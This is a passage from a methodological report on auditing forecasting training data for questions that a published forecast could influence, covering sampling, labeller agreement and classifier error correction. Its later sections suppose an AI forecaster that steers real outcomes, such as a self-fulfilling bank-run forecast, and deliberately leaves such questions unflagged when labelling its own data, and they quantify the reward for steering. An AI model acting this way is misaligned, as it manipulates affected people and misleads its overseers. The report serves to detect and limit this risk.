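| Crypto and finance | 3,500 | 180 | 9 | 5% | 1.75 points |
| Everything else | 5,000 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.7 points |

The labellers found 101 influenceable questions in 500, or 20.2%, but that is not the share, because the auditor deliberately drew too many political questions. Each topic's rate has to count in proportion to the topic's size:

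$$\hat s = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{y_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of questions in topic $h$, $N$ is the total, and $y_h$ is the number of influenceable questions among the $n_h$ labelled. The estimated share of influenceable questions is 10.0%, with an interval of about 8.1% to 11.8%. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 labels to give an interval this narrow.

Stratifying makes some labels count much more than others. Each of the two influenceable questions under "everything else" represents 36 questions in the set, while each political one represents about eight. One wrong label among the sports and weather questions therefore moves the share by 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for a political question.

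The closest precedent for an audit of this kind is *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied questions that people had posted about their own futures on Manifold, where users bet play money. Two assistants labelled 726 questions from five strata, and the researchers reweighted the labels to represent the whole population. One of their estimates, about outcomes that the person would not want, rested largely on nine questions from the random stratum.

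Wrong topic tags make a stratified estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the auditor uses the same tags to draw the sample and to compute the weights. Automatic tags are imperfect. For example, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, checked 100 of their machine-assigned Polymarket topics by hand and found 92 right, with some weather questions filed under "Twitter".

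A simple random sample is still better for a first audit because it needs no tags, and anyone can recount it later for a different purpose without weights. The 500 questions, 50 of them influenceable, are a simple random sample.

### Forty contracts on one election

Questions about the same event tend to get the same label, so an auditor learns much less from forty contracts on one election than from forty unrelated questions. Such groups are common. Saguillo and colleagues counted 17,218 yes/no questions on Polymarket in the year to April 2025, and 8,559 of them belonged to 1,578 multi-outcome markets. Among the political markets, 305 had the same end date, 5 November 2024, the day of the US election.

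The usual correction is to divide the number of labels by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which gives the effective sample size. Here $m$ is the number of questions per event and $\rho$ measures how alike their labels are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that groups of ten with a $\rho$ of only 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, which nearly halves the effective sample size.

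Influence labels are probably more alike than that. With $\rho = 0.5$, forty contracts on one election have a design effect of 20.5 and are worth about two independent questions. The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a group of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent questions, so adding more contracts would barely help. The value of $\rho$ also depends on what the auditor is measuring. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating a 95th percentile.

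The sampling method determines whether any of this widens the interval. If the auditor drew each of the 500 questions independently at random from the full list, the interval of 7.7% to 12.9% holds for this training set, however similar the labels are. An election with 40 contracts would contribute only about two of the 500 questions.

But an auditor may want to draw whole events, because labellers can then read the background once and label ten questions. With a within-event correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, fifty events of ten questions have an effective sample size of 91, and the interval widens to 5.4% to 17.9%. The correction for clustering is also necessary if the auditor wants to predict the share in the developer's next dataset, which will be about other elections.

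Finding all the groups is hard because related questions don't always share an event page. Saguillo and colleagues asked a language model to compare all 46,360 pairs of those 305 political markets. The model labelled 1,576 pairs dependent, but after an automatic filter and a check by hand, only 13 met their strict definition, in which one market's result settles part of the other's. Most of the rejected pairs had a looser tie, such as one market on a swing state and another on the presidency. A looser tie is enough for influence, because a forecast that discourages a party's voters could affect both results.

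### Training the labellers and settling disagreements

Labellers should see the question, its resolution rules, any background, the forecast date and the market price on that date, if there was one. They should not see the outcome, since hindsight biases the label. The title alone is not enough. The two assistants in *Crowds Believe in You* worked from titles and agreed 99.6% of the time on whether a question was about its creator, but only 64.7% of the time on how far the outcome depended on the creator, which is much closer to the judgement an audit of influence needs.

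A qualifying test helps catch labellers who have misread the codebook. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on securing AI systems that look up documents, gave 32 annotators a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%, and all of them passed. Two annotators then coded each paper independently, and a third person settled any disagreements.

The practice questions should include far more influenceable ones than the training set does, because people who look for something rare learn to say no. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blood images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this worse, because most students were wrong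 and voting amplifies the majority's error.

In a later field experiment, 290 people labelled images on a commercial platform, and 20% of the images without known answers were cancerous. The labellers also saw images with known answers, which gave them feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were, but they raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also reduced misses in the combined labels.

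The influenceable questions that labellers miss could affect the estimate more than the size of the sample does. When 20% of the images in their feedback were cancerous, groups of nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells in blood images. If labellers missed influenceable questions at that rate and never made the opposite mistake, the 50 they found would imply about 69 in the 500, or 14%, which is above the top of the interval. But judging a question about a rate cut is a different task from judging a blood image, and nobody seems to have measured the miss rate for influenceable questions.

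A pilot round of labelling on questions outside the sample will usually reveal gaps in the codebook. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports 66% agreement across several rounds of labelling on whether a text was stigmatising. Agreement fell to 39% in the round where a new annotator joined, and the team discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines. An auditor who changes the codebook after labelling has begun should have the earlier questions relabelled.

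Labelling every question twice may cost too much for a large sample. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), a single junior fact-checker labelled many of the posts. The researchers measured how often review changed the junior's answer on the posts that had a second label, and used that rate to correct the rest.

### Why 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.67

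Suppose two labellers each judged all 500 questions. They agreed on 470 (94%), marking 35 as influenceable and 435 as not. A third person then judged the other 30 and marked 15 of them as influenceable, bringing the number of influenceable questions to 50.

The 94% sounds better than it is, because most questions are easy to call uninfluenceable. If the splits went evenly in both directions, each labeller said yes to 10% of the questions. Two people who each said yes to a random 10% without reading anything would both say yes 1% of the time and both say no 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labellers got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

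$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.67$$

If half the questions had been influenceable, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 94% would have given a kappa of 0.88.

The same has happened in recent labelling projects. Annotators for *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) judged whether texts were relevant to social categories such as body weight, and those for the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) judged whether news articles were about uncertainty over economic policy.

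| Judgement | Source | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question influenceable? | Invented example | 94.0% | 0.67 |
| Does the question ask for a forecast or for advice? | *Crowds Believe in You* | 99.0% | 0.75 |
| Does the sentence quote market odds? | Ibrahim and Zaki | 96.4% | About 0 |
| Does the paper pass a strict screening rule? | *Protection Is Not One Event* | 92.4% | 0.64 |
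| Is the text relevant to body weight? | *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* | 89.6% | 0.69 |
| Is the article about policy uncertainty? | *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* | 87.5% | 0.74 |
| How far does the outcome depend on the person asking? | *Crowds Believe in You* | 64.7% | 0.49 |

The kappa is near zero because almost every sentence in the sample quoted odds. This put chance agreement at 96.4%, which left the labellers little room to exceed it. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and is 0.96 for this sample.

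AC1 would be 0.93 for the 500 questions, but that shouldn't reassure an auditor, because AC1 can be positive even when labellers answer at random from the same lopsided distribution (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026). Two people who each said yes to a random 10% of questions without reading them would score 0.78.

The yes labels alone are more informative because the share is calculated by counting them. The two labellers gave 100 yes labels in total, and 70 of these matched a yes from the other labeller, so agreement on influenceable questions is 70%. Agreement on the no labels is 97%.

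The 30 splits add further uncertainty. The share would be 7% if the third person had called them all uninfluenceable, and 13% if they had all been called influenceable. That range is as wide as the one from sampling, and labelling more questions would narrow only the sampling interval. Allowing for both, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

Kappa doesn't show whether one labeller is stricter than the other, either. If all 30 splits had gone the same way, with one labeller finding 65 influenceable questions and the other 35, kappa would still be 0.67. In the *Illinois* corpus, the low figure for body weight came from two raters who had different base rates but rarely disagreed on clear cases. The auditor should publish each labeller's count of yes labels, along with the full table of agreements and splits from before the third person stepped in.

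Kappa needs an interval as well. For the 500 questions, the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.78. On the Polish index, one pair of coders had only 40 articles in common, and their kappa of 0.47 had an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which covers nearly the whole range from poor to good agreement.

### What labellers can and can't know

A labeller can look up the answers to some parts of the decision tree, such as who decides the outcome and when it became final. They can also partly check public attention by seeing whether news outlets quote odds on similar questions. Ibrahim and Zaki matched 918 sentences in English-language news from 2024 and 2025 to the particular markets whose odds the sentences quoted, and found that a market's existing prominence predicted quotation far better than its latest price movement.

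Two labellers who share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong label, and nobody can look up whether a forecast of 90% would have led to a different outcome than one of 10%. For example, if 20 of the 50 questions labelled influenceable are about which words a politician will use, but politicians pay no attention to the odds, the true share is 6% rather than 10%. The labellers would still agree 94% of the time.

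There is some evidence that people are bad at guessing what influences others. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 political messages in a large experiment and asked 1,524 political professionals to predict them. The professionals did barely better than chance. Neither experience nor expertise on the issue helped, although 91% of them worked directly on messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

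Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, but every group expected larger effects than the researchers found. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 predictions of research results and also found that people overestimated effects, though the average prediction was still a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident were less accurate.

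People miss rare things, which would make the measured share too low, but they also overestimate how much others respond to a message, which would make it too high. The same labeller could make both errors, and it is hard to say which would be larger.

Specialists are worth hiring for their factual knowledge. An election specialist knows how close a race was on the forecast date, and a trader knows how little money it would take to move a thinly traded price. But given Broockman and colleagues' results, the auditor shouldn't let a specialist overrule the others on how much a forecast would affect the outcome.

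Labelling improves with little extra work if each labeller estimates the influence size in percentage points and the auditor applies the threshold afterwards. Two labellers who write 0.8 and 1.2 nearly agree, but they would give opposite answers to a yes/no question with a one-point threshold. Graded answers also let the auditor average several people's estimates, which DellaVigna and Vivalt's results support, and move to a ten-point threshold without relabelling.

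Language models could provide a second estimate of these sizes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models predict the results of economics experiments from their published plans. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For an event with a 50% chance of happening, one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations, so that error is between two and three points. A model with errors of that size might distinguish a ten-point influence from none, but it is too imprecise for the one-point threshold.

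The best check on the labels would be to mix anchor questions, whose influence size somebody has measured, into the sample without telling the labellers which ones they are. Anchors with zero influence are easy to find, because any question whose outcome was fixed before the forecast can serve as one.

An anchor with a known positive effect requires an experiment. The gym question is a good candidate, since thousands of people can each ask it about themselves. The auditor randomly shows half of them a forecast of 90% and the other half a forecast of 10%, then compares how many in each group go to the gym. With 200 people per group, the measured difference is accurate to within about ten percentage points. Accuracy to within one point would take about 19,000 people per group.

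Nobody can run an election that way. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that a platform could vary what it displays while the news stays the same, or that researchers could use outages and the dates on which newsrooms began to publish market prices. They add that outsiders can do little of this without help from a platform or a newsroom. Until someone does such a study, an auditor can check labellers' judgements against measurements on gym visits and similar personal choices, but has to trust their judgements on elections.

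## Labelling with a classifier and correcting its errors

Labelling questions by hand is slow. An expert forecaster who checked the answers to 100 generated questions for Bosse and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on each. At that pace, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to judge all 10,000 questions in the running example. A classifier, meaning any automatic procedure for labelling questions, can label them all in an afternoon. It will make mistakes, but the auditor can estimate its error rates from a random sample of hand-labelled questions and use them to correct the total.

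### Keyword rules and language models

The simplest classifier is a keyword rule, which flags a question if it contains a word such as "say", "mention" or "nominee". It takes almost no computation, gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why it flagged a question. But it can't tell two meanings of a word apart. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that a keyword rule had put 15,542 esports markets under military and geopolitics because "strike" matched the name of the video game Counter-Strike. Two weeks earlier, Nechepurenko had counted 47,580 markets in that category, so about a third of them were probably video-game matches.

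A language model reads the whole text of a question and rarely confuses one about an air strike with one about a video game. Nechepurenko estimates that a small model could re-sort 853,774 markets for $30 to $80. The prompt should contain everything the human labellers see, including the codebook. It should also state the audience and the threshold, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

The auditor should have the model write down its answer at each step of the decision tree and its estimate of the influence size, because a bare yes or no is hard to check. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, a 2026 case study of how people and language models label evaluative language, the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know what the annotators had focused on.

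Step 2 of the tree asks whether the people involved could still change the outcome. It needs separate treatment because the answer depends on a date. Nechepurenko had models from two companies look up when the events behind 45 markets happened, and they gave the same date for only 57.8%. They agreed on 78.9% of military and corporate events but only 35.7% of formal regulatory processes, where the announcement and the effective date can be weeks apart. For an influence audit, the relevant date is the last day the deciders could have changed their minds, and the prompt has to specify it.

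### What the published figures measure

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a classifier for influenceable questions. The closest figures come from researchers who sorted market questions for other reasons.

Saguillo and colleagues labelled Polymarket questions by topic, and 92 of 100 labels checked by hand were correct. A model turned each question and each of seven topic names into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and each question got the topic with the closest numbers. The researchers counted "politics" as the correct label for a market on what a politician would say. But that label groups a question that one speaker can settle with a question about a landslide election, so even a perfect topic classifier would not tell an auditor which questions are influenceable.

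If a tenth of the questions are influenceable, a classifier that never flags any of them is right 90% of the time, so even 92% accuracy on influence itself would be only two percentage points better.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had three language models classify the topics of 558 Polymarket events whose outcomes users had formally disputed. The models agreed fully on 457 events (81.9%) and largely on another 98. The researchers checked only the remaining three by hand, so they measured agreement between the models, not accuracy. All three were mention markets, in which one person can change the outcome by saying a word, and these are the questions an influence audit most needs to label correctly.

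A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues also asked five models, three times each, how 259 disputed markets should resolve, and compared the answers with the final rulings. OpenAI's gpt-4o-search-preview and DeepSeek V3.1 were about equally consistent, with very stable answers across the three runs on 86% and 88% of the markets. But the OpenAI model matched the ruling on only 71% of them, while DeepSeek matched it on 90%.

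Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro settle 1,499 generated questions and used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for the 131 where they disagreed. Some questions can't be settled, for example because the named source never published the figure, and these should be annulled. The Gemini copies alone would have annulled none, and all five annulments came from Opus. The expert who checked 100 questions found three that should have been annulled, and the system had annulled one of them. If no copy of a labelling model ever answers "cannot tell", a majority vote among the copies won't either, even when that is the right answer.

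The third figure comes from a rule-based classifier that sorts markets by whether an event or a deadline settles them. Nechepurenko ran it on 32 markets linked to documented cases of suspected insider trading and reports that it could not classify 14 of them. His market-by-market list marks 20 as unclassifiable, so the true number may be higher. The markets' wording was often ambiguous. A "strike" on Iran might be a bombing, a cyberattack or an attack by a proxy, and "custody" might begin with a capture at sea or a transfer from another country.

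This figure measures whether a question's wording picks out a single moment, which is largely separate from whether people can influence the outcome. For example, the ballot measure question is clearly worded but has an influence size of 20 points. Ambiguity matters mainly at step 4 of the tree, where someone has to interpret the rule.

### Correcting the share with two error rates

An auditor uses the hand labels to estimate the classifier's sensitivity (the fraction of influenceable questions it flags) and specificity (the fraction of uninfluenceable questions it does not flag). The earlier sample of 500 had only 50 influenceable questions, too few to measure sensitivity well. Suppose the auditor therefore doubles the random sample to 1,000 questions and the labellers find 100 influenceable ones.

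| Hand label | Classifier flags it | Classifier doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenceable | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not influenceable | 54 | 846 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 85/100 = 0.85 and specificity is 846/900 = 0.94. Across all 10,000 questions the classifier flags 1,400, or 14%.

Let $s$ be the true share, $f$ the flagged share, $a$ the sensitivity and $b$ the specificity. The flagged questions are the influenceable ones that the classifier catches, plus the uninfluenceable ones that it flags by mistake:

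$$f = a s + (1-b)(1-s) = (a+b-1)\,s + (1-b)$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{f+b-1}{a+b-1} = \frac{0.14+0.94-1}{0.85+0.94-1} = \frac{0.08}{0.79} \approx 10.1\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. By this formula, roughly 540 of the 1,400 flagged questions are false alarms, because the classifier wrongly flags 6% of the about 9,000 uninfluenceable questions.

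For the same reason, the corrected share depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.94, the corrected share would fall from 10.1% to 0.04/0.75, or 5.3%. The same four-point drop in sensitivity would raise it only to 10.7%. At a specificity of 0.86, false alarms would account for all the flags, and below that the formula gives a negative share.

With 900 uninfluenceable questions, the measured specificity of 0.94 is accurate to within about 1.6 points, so a true specificity of 0.90 is unlikely. With only 100 questions, a true value of 0.90 would be within the margin of error. An auditor should therefore measure specificity on many ordinary questions about temperatures and prices.

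The denominator, $a+b-1$, measures how much better the classifier is than guessing. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect classifier, and statisticians call it Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable as J shrinks, and that J can vary a lot for a single labeller. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, marked other models' answers to exam questions, its J was 0.64 on a smaller Gemma model's math answers, 0.18 on the same model's biology answers, and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers.

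The classifier's error rates should be measured on the dataset under audit, not reused from an earlier one. Fiedler tried the equivalent of reusing them, by applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers. In biology, this ranked the less accurate model higher, with apparent confidence.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the two error rates and measures the classifier's overall bias directly:

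1. Run the classifier on all 10,000 questions. It flags 14.0%.
2. Compare it with the labellers on the 1,000 hand-labelled questions. It flags 139 where they found 100, so it overstates the share by 3.9 points.
3. Subtract the overstatement. The estimate is 14.0% − 3.9%, or 10.1%.

With $\hat Y_j$ as the classifier's label for question $j$, $Y_j$ as the hand label (both 1 or 0) and $m$ as the number of hand labels, this is

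$$\hat s = f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

The 14.0% has no sampling error, because the classifier labelled every question in the set. Only the 3.9 points could change with a different random sample.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the auditor choose how much weight $\lambda$ to give the classifier. The estimate is the hand-labelled share plus $\lambda$ times the flagged share in the whole set minus the flagged share in the sample, with the subtraction done first. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the classifier, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary version above. The best weight here is about 0.59.

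| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hand labels alone | 10.0% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 10.1% | 8.1% to 12.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.1% | 8.5% to 11.7% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 10.1% | 8.7% to 11.4% |

Rogan and Gladen's formula gives a wider interval than the hand labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples, and that for yes/no labels its best-weighted version is as precise as any such estimate can be. In this example, that version narrows the interval as much as about 880 extra hand labels would, which would take some 190 hours at 13 minutes each.

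These proofs assume that the hand-labelled questions are a random draw from the same set. Rogan and Gladen's formula is still useful when they aren't. For example, an auditor might deliberately collect 300 influenceable questions and 300 others to measure the error rates well. Prediction-powered inference would then give a biased estimate, because the auditor chose the 50% share, but the sensitivity and specificity are still valid if the collected questions are typical of their kind.

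### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the auditor have experts label a larger share of some kinds of question than others without biasing the result. *LUCID* (2026), a paper on checking language models' reasoning, presents it alongside prediction-powered inference. In both methods, a cheap, biased labeller rates every item and experts label a sample. In design-based supervised learning, the auditor also sets and records each question's chance of being sampled.

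1. The classifier labels all 10,000 questions.
2. The auditor chooses the chances. Say labellers will judge a random 500 of the 1,400 flagged questions (a chance of about 36%) and a random 500 of the 8,600 unflagged ones (about 6%).
3. For each hand-labelled question, the auditor takes the difference between the hand label and the machine label, divides it by the question's chance, and adds the result to the machine label. Other questions keep the machine label.
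4. The auditor averages all 10,000 adjusted labels.

In symbols, with $\pi_i$ as the chance and $R_i$ equal to 1 if labellers judged question $i$ and 0 otherwise, the adjusted label is

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat Y_i)$$

Suppose the labellers find 307 of the 500 flagged questions influenceable, and 9 of the 500 unflagged ones. Each of the 193 false alarms represents 2.8 flagged questions, so it lowers the total by 2.8. Each of the 9 misses raises it by 17.2. The total is 1,400 − 193 × 2.8 + 9 × 17.2, or about 1,014 questions, which is again 10.1%. The interval is 9.0% to 11.3%, narrower than any in the table for the same number of hand labels.

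The drawback is that nine questions now account for about 155 of the 1,014, so one wrong label among the unflagged questions changes the share by 0.17 percentage points. A second labeller is worth paying for on the unflagged questions.

The adjusted labels can also go into a regression, for example to test whether questions with short time windows are more often influenceable. Social scientists mostly use the method this way, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that it brought false positives down to the expected rate but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. An auditor comparing the influenceable shares of two datasets might therefore conclude too readily that they don't differ.

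*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of a corpus, which is usually enough for this kind of correction. That range suits a set of 10,000 questions, but 5% of a million questions would be 50,000 labels, far more than needed. In *Future-as-Label*, 5% of the 5,120 training questions would be 256, probably too few to contain many influenceable questions.

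All of these methods move the estimate towards the share the labellers would have found if they had labelled the whole set. If the labellers overlook influenceable questions, as people tend to do with rare things, the corrected share will be too low. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem, but nobody yet has the measured outcomes that would show how noisy hand labels of influence are.

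### Errors that cluster in one topic

Random labelling mistakes mostly add noise, while systematic ones push the labels in one direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives consistently misclassifying certain topics as an example of a systematic error. The Counter-Strike markets show this kind of error, as do Saguillo and colleagues' results on dependent election markets, where eight ambiguous markets were involved in 1,469 invalid pairs.

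Clustered errors don't bias the estimate of the overall share as long as the hand labels are a random sample of the same set, but they do if someone reuses the error rates on a set with a different mix of topics. Suppose all 540 false alarms are on the 3,500 crypto and finance questions, and the developer then removes those questions. About 820 (12.6%) of the remaining 6,500 questions are influenceable. The classifier flags 85% of these, or 10.7% of the remaining set, and raises no false alarms. An auditor who still used a specificity of 0.94 would correct for false alarms that aren't there and report 6.0%, less than half the true share.

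The auditor can detect clustered errors by computing sensitivity and specificity separately for each topic and by reading a few dozen false alarms together. If most of the false alarms share a word or a question template, the errors are clustered.

### Biases in the labelling model

Language models have biases that don't depend on the topic. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists a tendency to favour options that come earlier in a list, and another to favour longer, more detailed options. To test for the order effect, an auditor can have the model label a few hundred questions twice, swapping the order of "influenceable" and "not influenceable", and count how many labels change.

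*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that social-desirability bias, a pull towards answers that sound acceptable, materially distorts estimates of how common something is. This bias could make a model less likely to label a question as influenceable when that would mean a judge or a central banker responds to betting odds. This is a guess, but an auditor can check it by comparing the model's miss rate on questions about respected institutions with its miss rate on questions about podcast hosts.

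### Prompts tuned until the share looks good

A developer who wants to report a low share of influenceable questions can try several prompts and publish the result from the one that flags the fewest. Baumann and colleagues measured how much such choices can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, they could produce a statistically significant false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases.

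Even honest researchers who made a reasonable choice of model and prompt would reach the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models in the study. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology, and it had no correlation with how well human labellers agreed with each other. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but model accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk, and prompt wording less than 1%.

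Their hypotheses were about differences between groups of texts, while an audit has the simpler job of estimating one share. The correction also removes most of the temptation to choose a prompt for the result it gives. Prediction-powered inference is unbiased for any classifier that the auditor fixed before looking at the hand labels, so a bad prompt only widens the interval. If the true share is 10%, a prompt that flags 8% of questions and one that flags 20% should both lead to an estimate of about 10% after correction.

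The guarantee fails if the auditor tunes the prompt on the same hand labels that later measure its errors. The prompt will fit those particular questions, so the auditor will count too few errors and make too small a correction. The auditor can avoid this by tuning the prompt on practice questions and freezing it before looking at the random sample. Publishing every prompt tried, with the share of questions each one flagged, lets outsiders check whether the published share was the lowest of those obtained.

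### Hindsight

The labelling model should not have access to the outcome, for the same reason that human labellers shouldn't. Keeping the outcome out of the prompt isn't enough, because the training data of a model released in late 2026 probably includes how most questions from 2024 and 2025 turned out.

Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing the outcome affects influence labels. Nechepurenko gave a model the opening price, the last price before the event and the final outcome for 20 markets, and asked it to classify how the price had moved. It classified all 20 as having moved sharply before the event and none as ambiguous. But he had picked the 20 most extreme markets and considers the result nearly mechanical, so it is weak evidence about the effect of knowing the outcome.

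A better test is to compare questions on the same topic from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. If the model flags a much larger share of the later questions, whose answers it can't know, hindsight is probably making it flag too few of the earlier ones. Letting the model search the web brings the problem back, so the auditor should run the search for step 2 separately and tell the model only whether the outcome was already fixed on the forecast date.

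### A forecaster that labels its own training data

Developers often find it most convenient to label questions with the model they are about to train, or a closely related one. Hand labels will still correct the estimate of the overall share, but they won't correct the labels on individual questions, which a developer may want to use to drop the influenceable questions. In the design-based example, dropping every flagged question would leave 8,600, about 155 of them still influenceable. If the forecaster did the labelling, these would be the questions where it failed to recognise, or at least to report, that a forecast could influence the outcome.

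The forecaster would then train on the influenceable questions it had failed to flag, and labelling with more copies of it wouldn't help, as Gemini's missing annulments suggest. A model that had already learned to steer outcomes would also have a reason to leave such questions unflagged, though nobody has reported this happening. A developer can check by having another company's model label the same questions and comparing the two models' miss rates on the hand-labelled sample. Telling a 15% miss rate from a 20% one would take several hundred hand-labelled influenceable questions.

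## What the share implies about the reward for steering

An audit might find that a published forecast could influence 10% of a dataset's questions, but that share doesn't measure how much reward a model could earn by influencing them. The Brier score's formula limits that reward. No published paper seems to state the limit in this form, so the short derivation below gives every step.

### The limit for one question

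Suppose an honest forecaster publishes $q$, and the event then has probability $q$. The expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$. A forecaster that steers publishes a different forecast $p'$, after which the event has probability $q'$. Its expected score is

$$(p'-q')^2 + q'(1-q')$$

Lower scores are better, so steering gains

$$q(1-q) - q'(1-q') - (p'-q')^2$$

The last term is the cost of publishing an inaccurate forecast. It can only reduce the gain, so dropping it gives an upper limit. Let $d$ be the amount by which steering moves the probability, so that $q' = q + d$. Multiplying out gives

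$$q(1-q) - (q+d)(1-q-d) = d^2 - d(1-2q)$$

The forecaster can push the probability up or down, whichever pays better, but never by more than the question's influence size $\delta$. Therefore

$$\text{gain} \le \delta\,|1-2q| + \delta^2$$

An expected Brier score also can't fall below zero, so the gain can't exceed the honest score $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. The table shows whichever limit is lower.

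| Honest forecast | Honest score | Most that steering gains, δ = 1 point | δ = 5 points | δ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.0041 | 0.0225 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0425 | 0.09 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.0095 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

A forecaster gains nine times as much from raising an event's probability from 70% to 75% as from raising it from 50% to 55%. An event with a 55% chance is almost as hard to predict as one with a 50% chance, so that change brings little reward. A forecaster gains the most from questions at 50% only if its influence is very large. If it could make the outcome certain, it would gain the full 0.25.

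Filters that favour uncertain questions therefore have opposite effects on the reward for steering. The 30% to 70% range that Bosse and colleagues asked for probably raises the share of influenceable questions, but it limits the gain from a five-point nudge to 0.0225 per question.

### How the outcome responds to the forecast

A forecaster can reach the limit only if the outcome responds to the forecast in a particular way. Suppose a ballot measure has a 70% chance of passing, but newspapers report any forecast of 75% or more, and the publicity raises the chance to 75%. Both 70% and 75% are honest forecasts, because each matches the probability that follows from publishing it. Choosing 75% lowers the expected score from 0.21 to 0.1875, an improvement of the full 0.0225. A forecaster that picks 75% for this reason is steering, even though its forecast is accurate.

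If the probability instead rises steadily with the forecast, by $\delta$ from one end of the scale to the other, steering earns far less. For $\delta$ below one half, the best forecast gains

$$\frac{\delta^2(1-2q)^2}{4(1-2\delta)}$$

as long as that forecast lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $q = 0.7$ this is 0.00011, about 200 times less than the limit. In the earlier ballot example the gain was 0.0027, while the limit for its 20-point influence size is 0.12. On a coin-flip question, a steady response of this kind gives no reward for steering at all.

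Real responses to forecasts could be smooth, abrupt or something in between, and nobody has measured them. A jump seems most likely where people coordinate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a forecast that makes a run probable scores as well as one that makes it improbable. The formula also implies that a forecast of 100% gets the best expected score, 0.054, because it makes a run 94.6% likely.

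### From one question to a dataset

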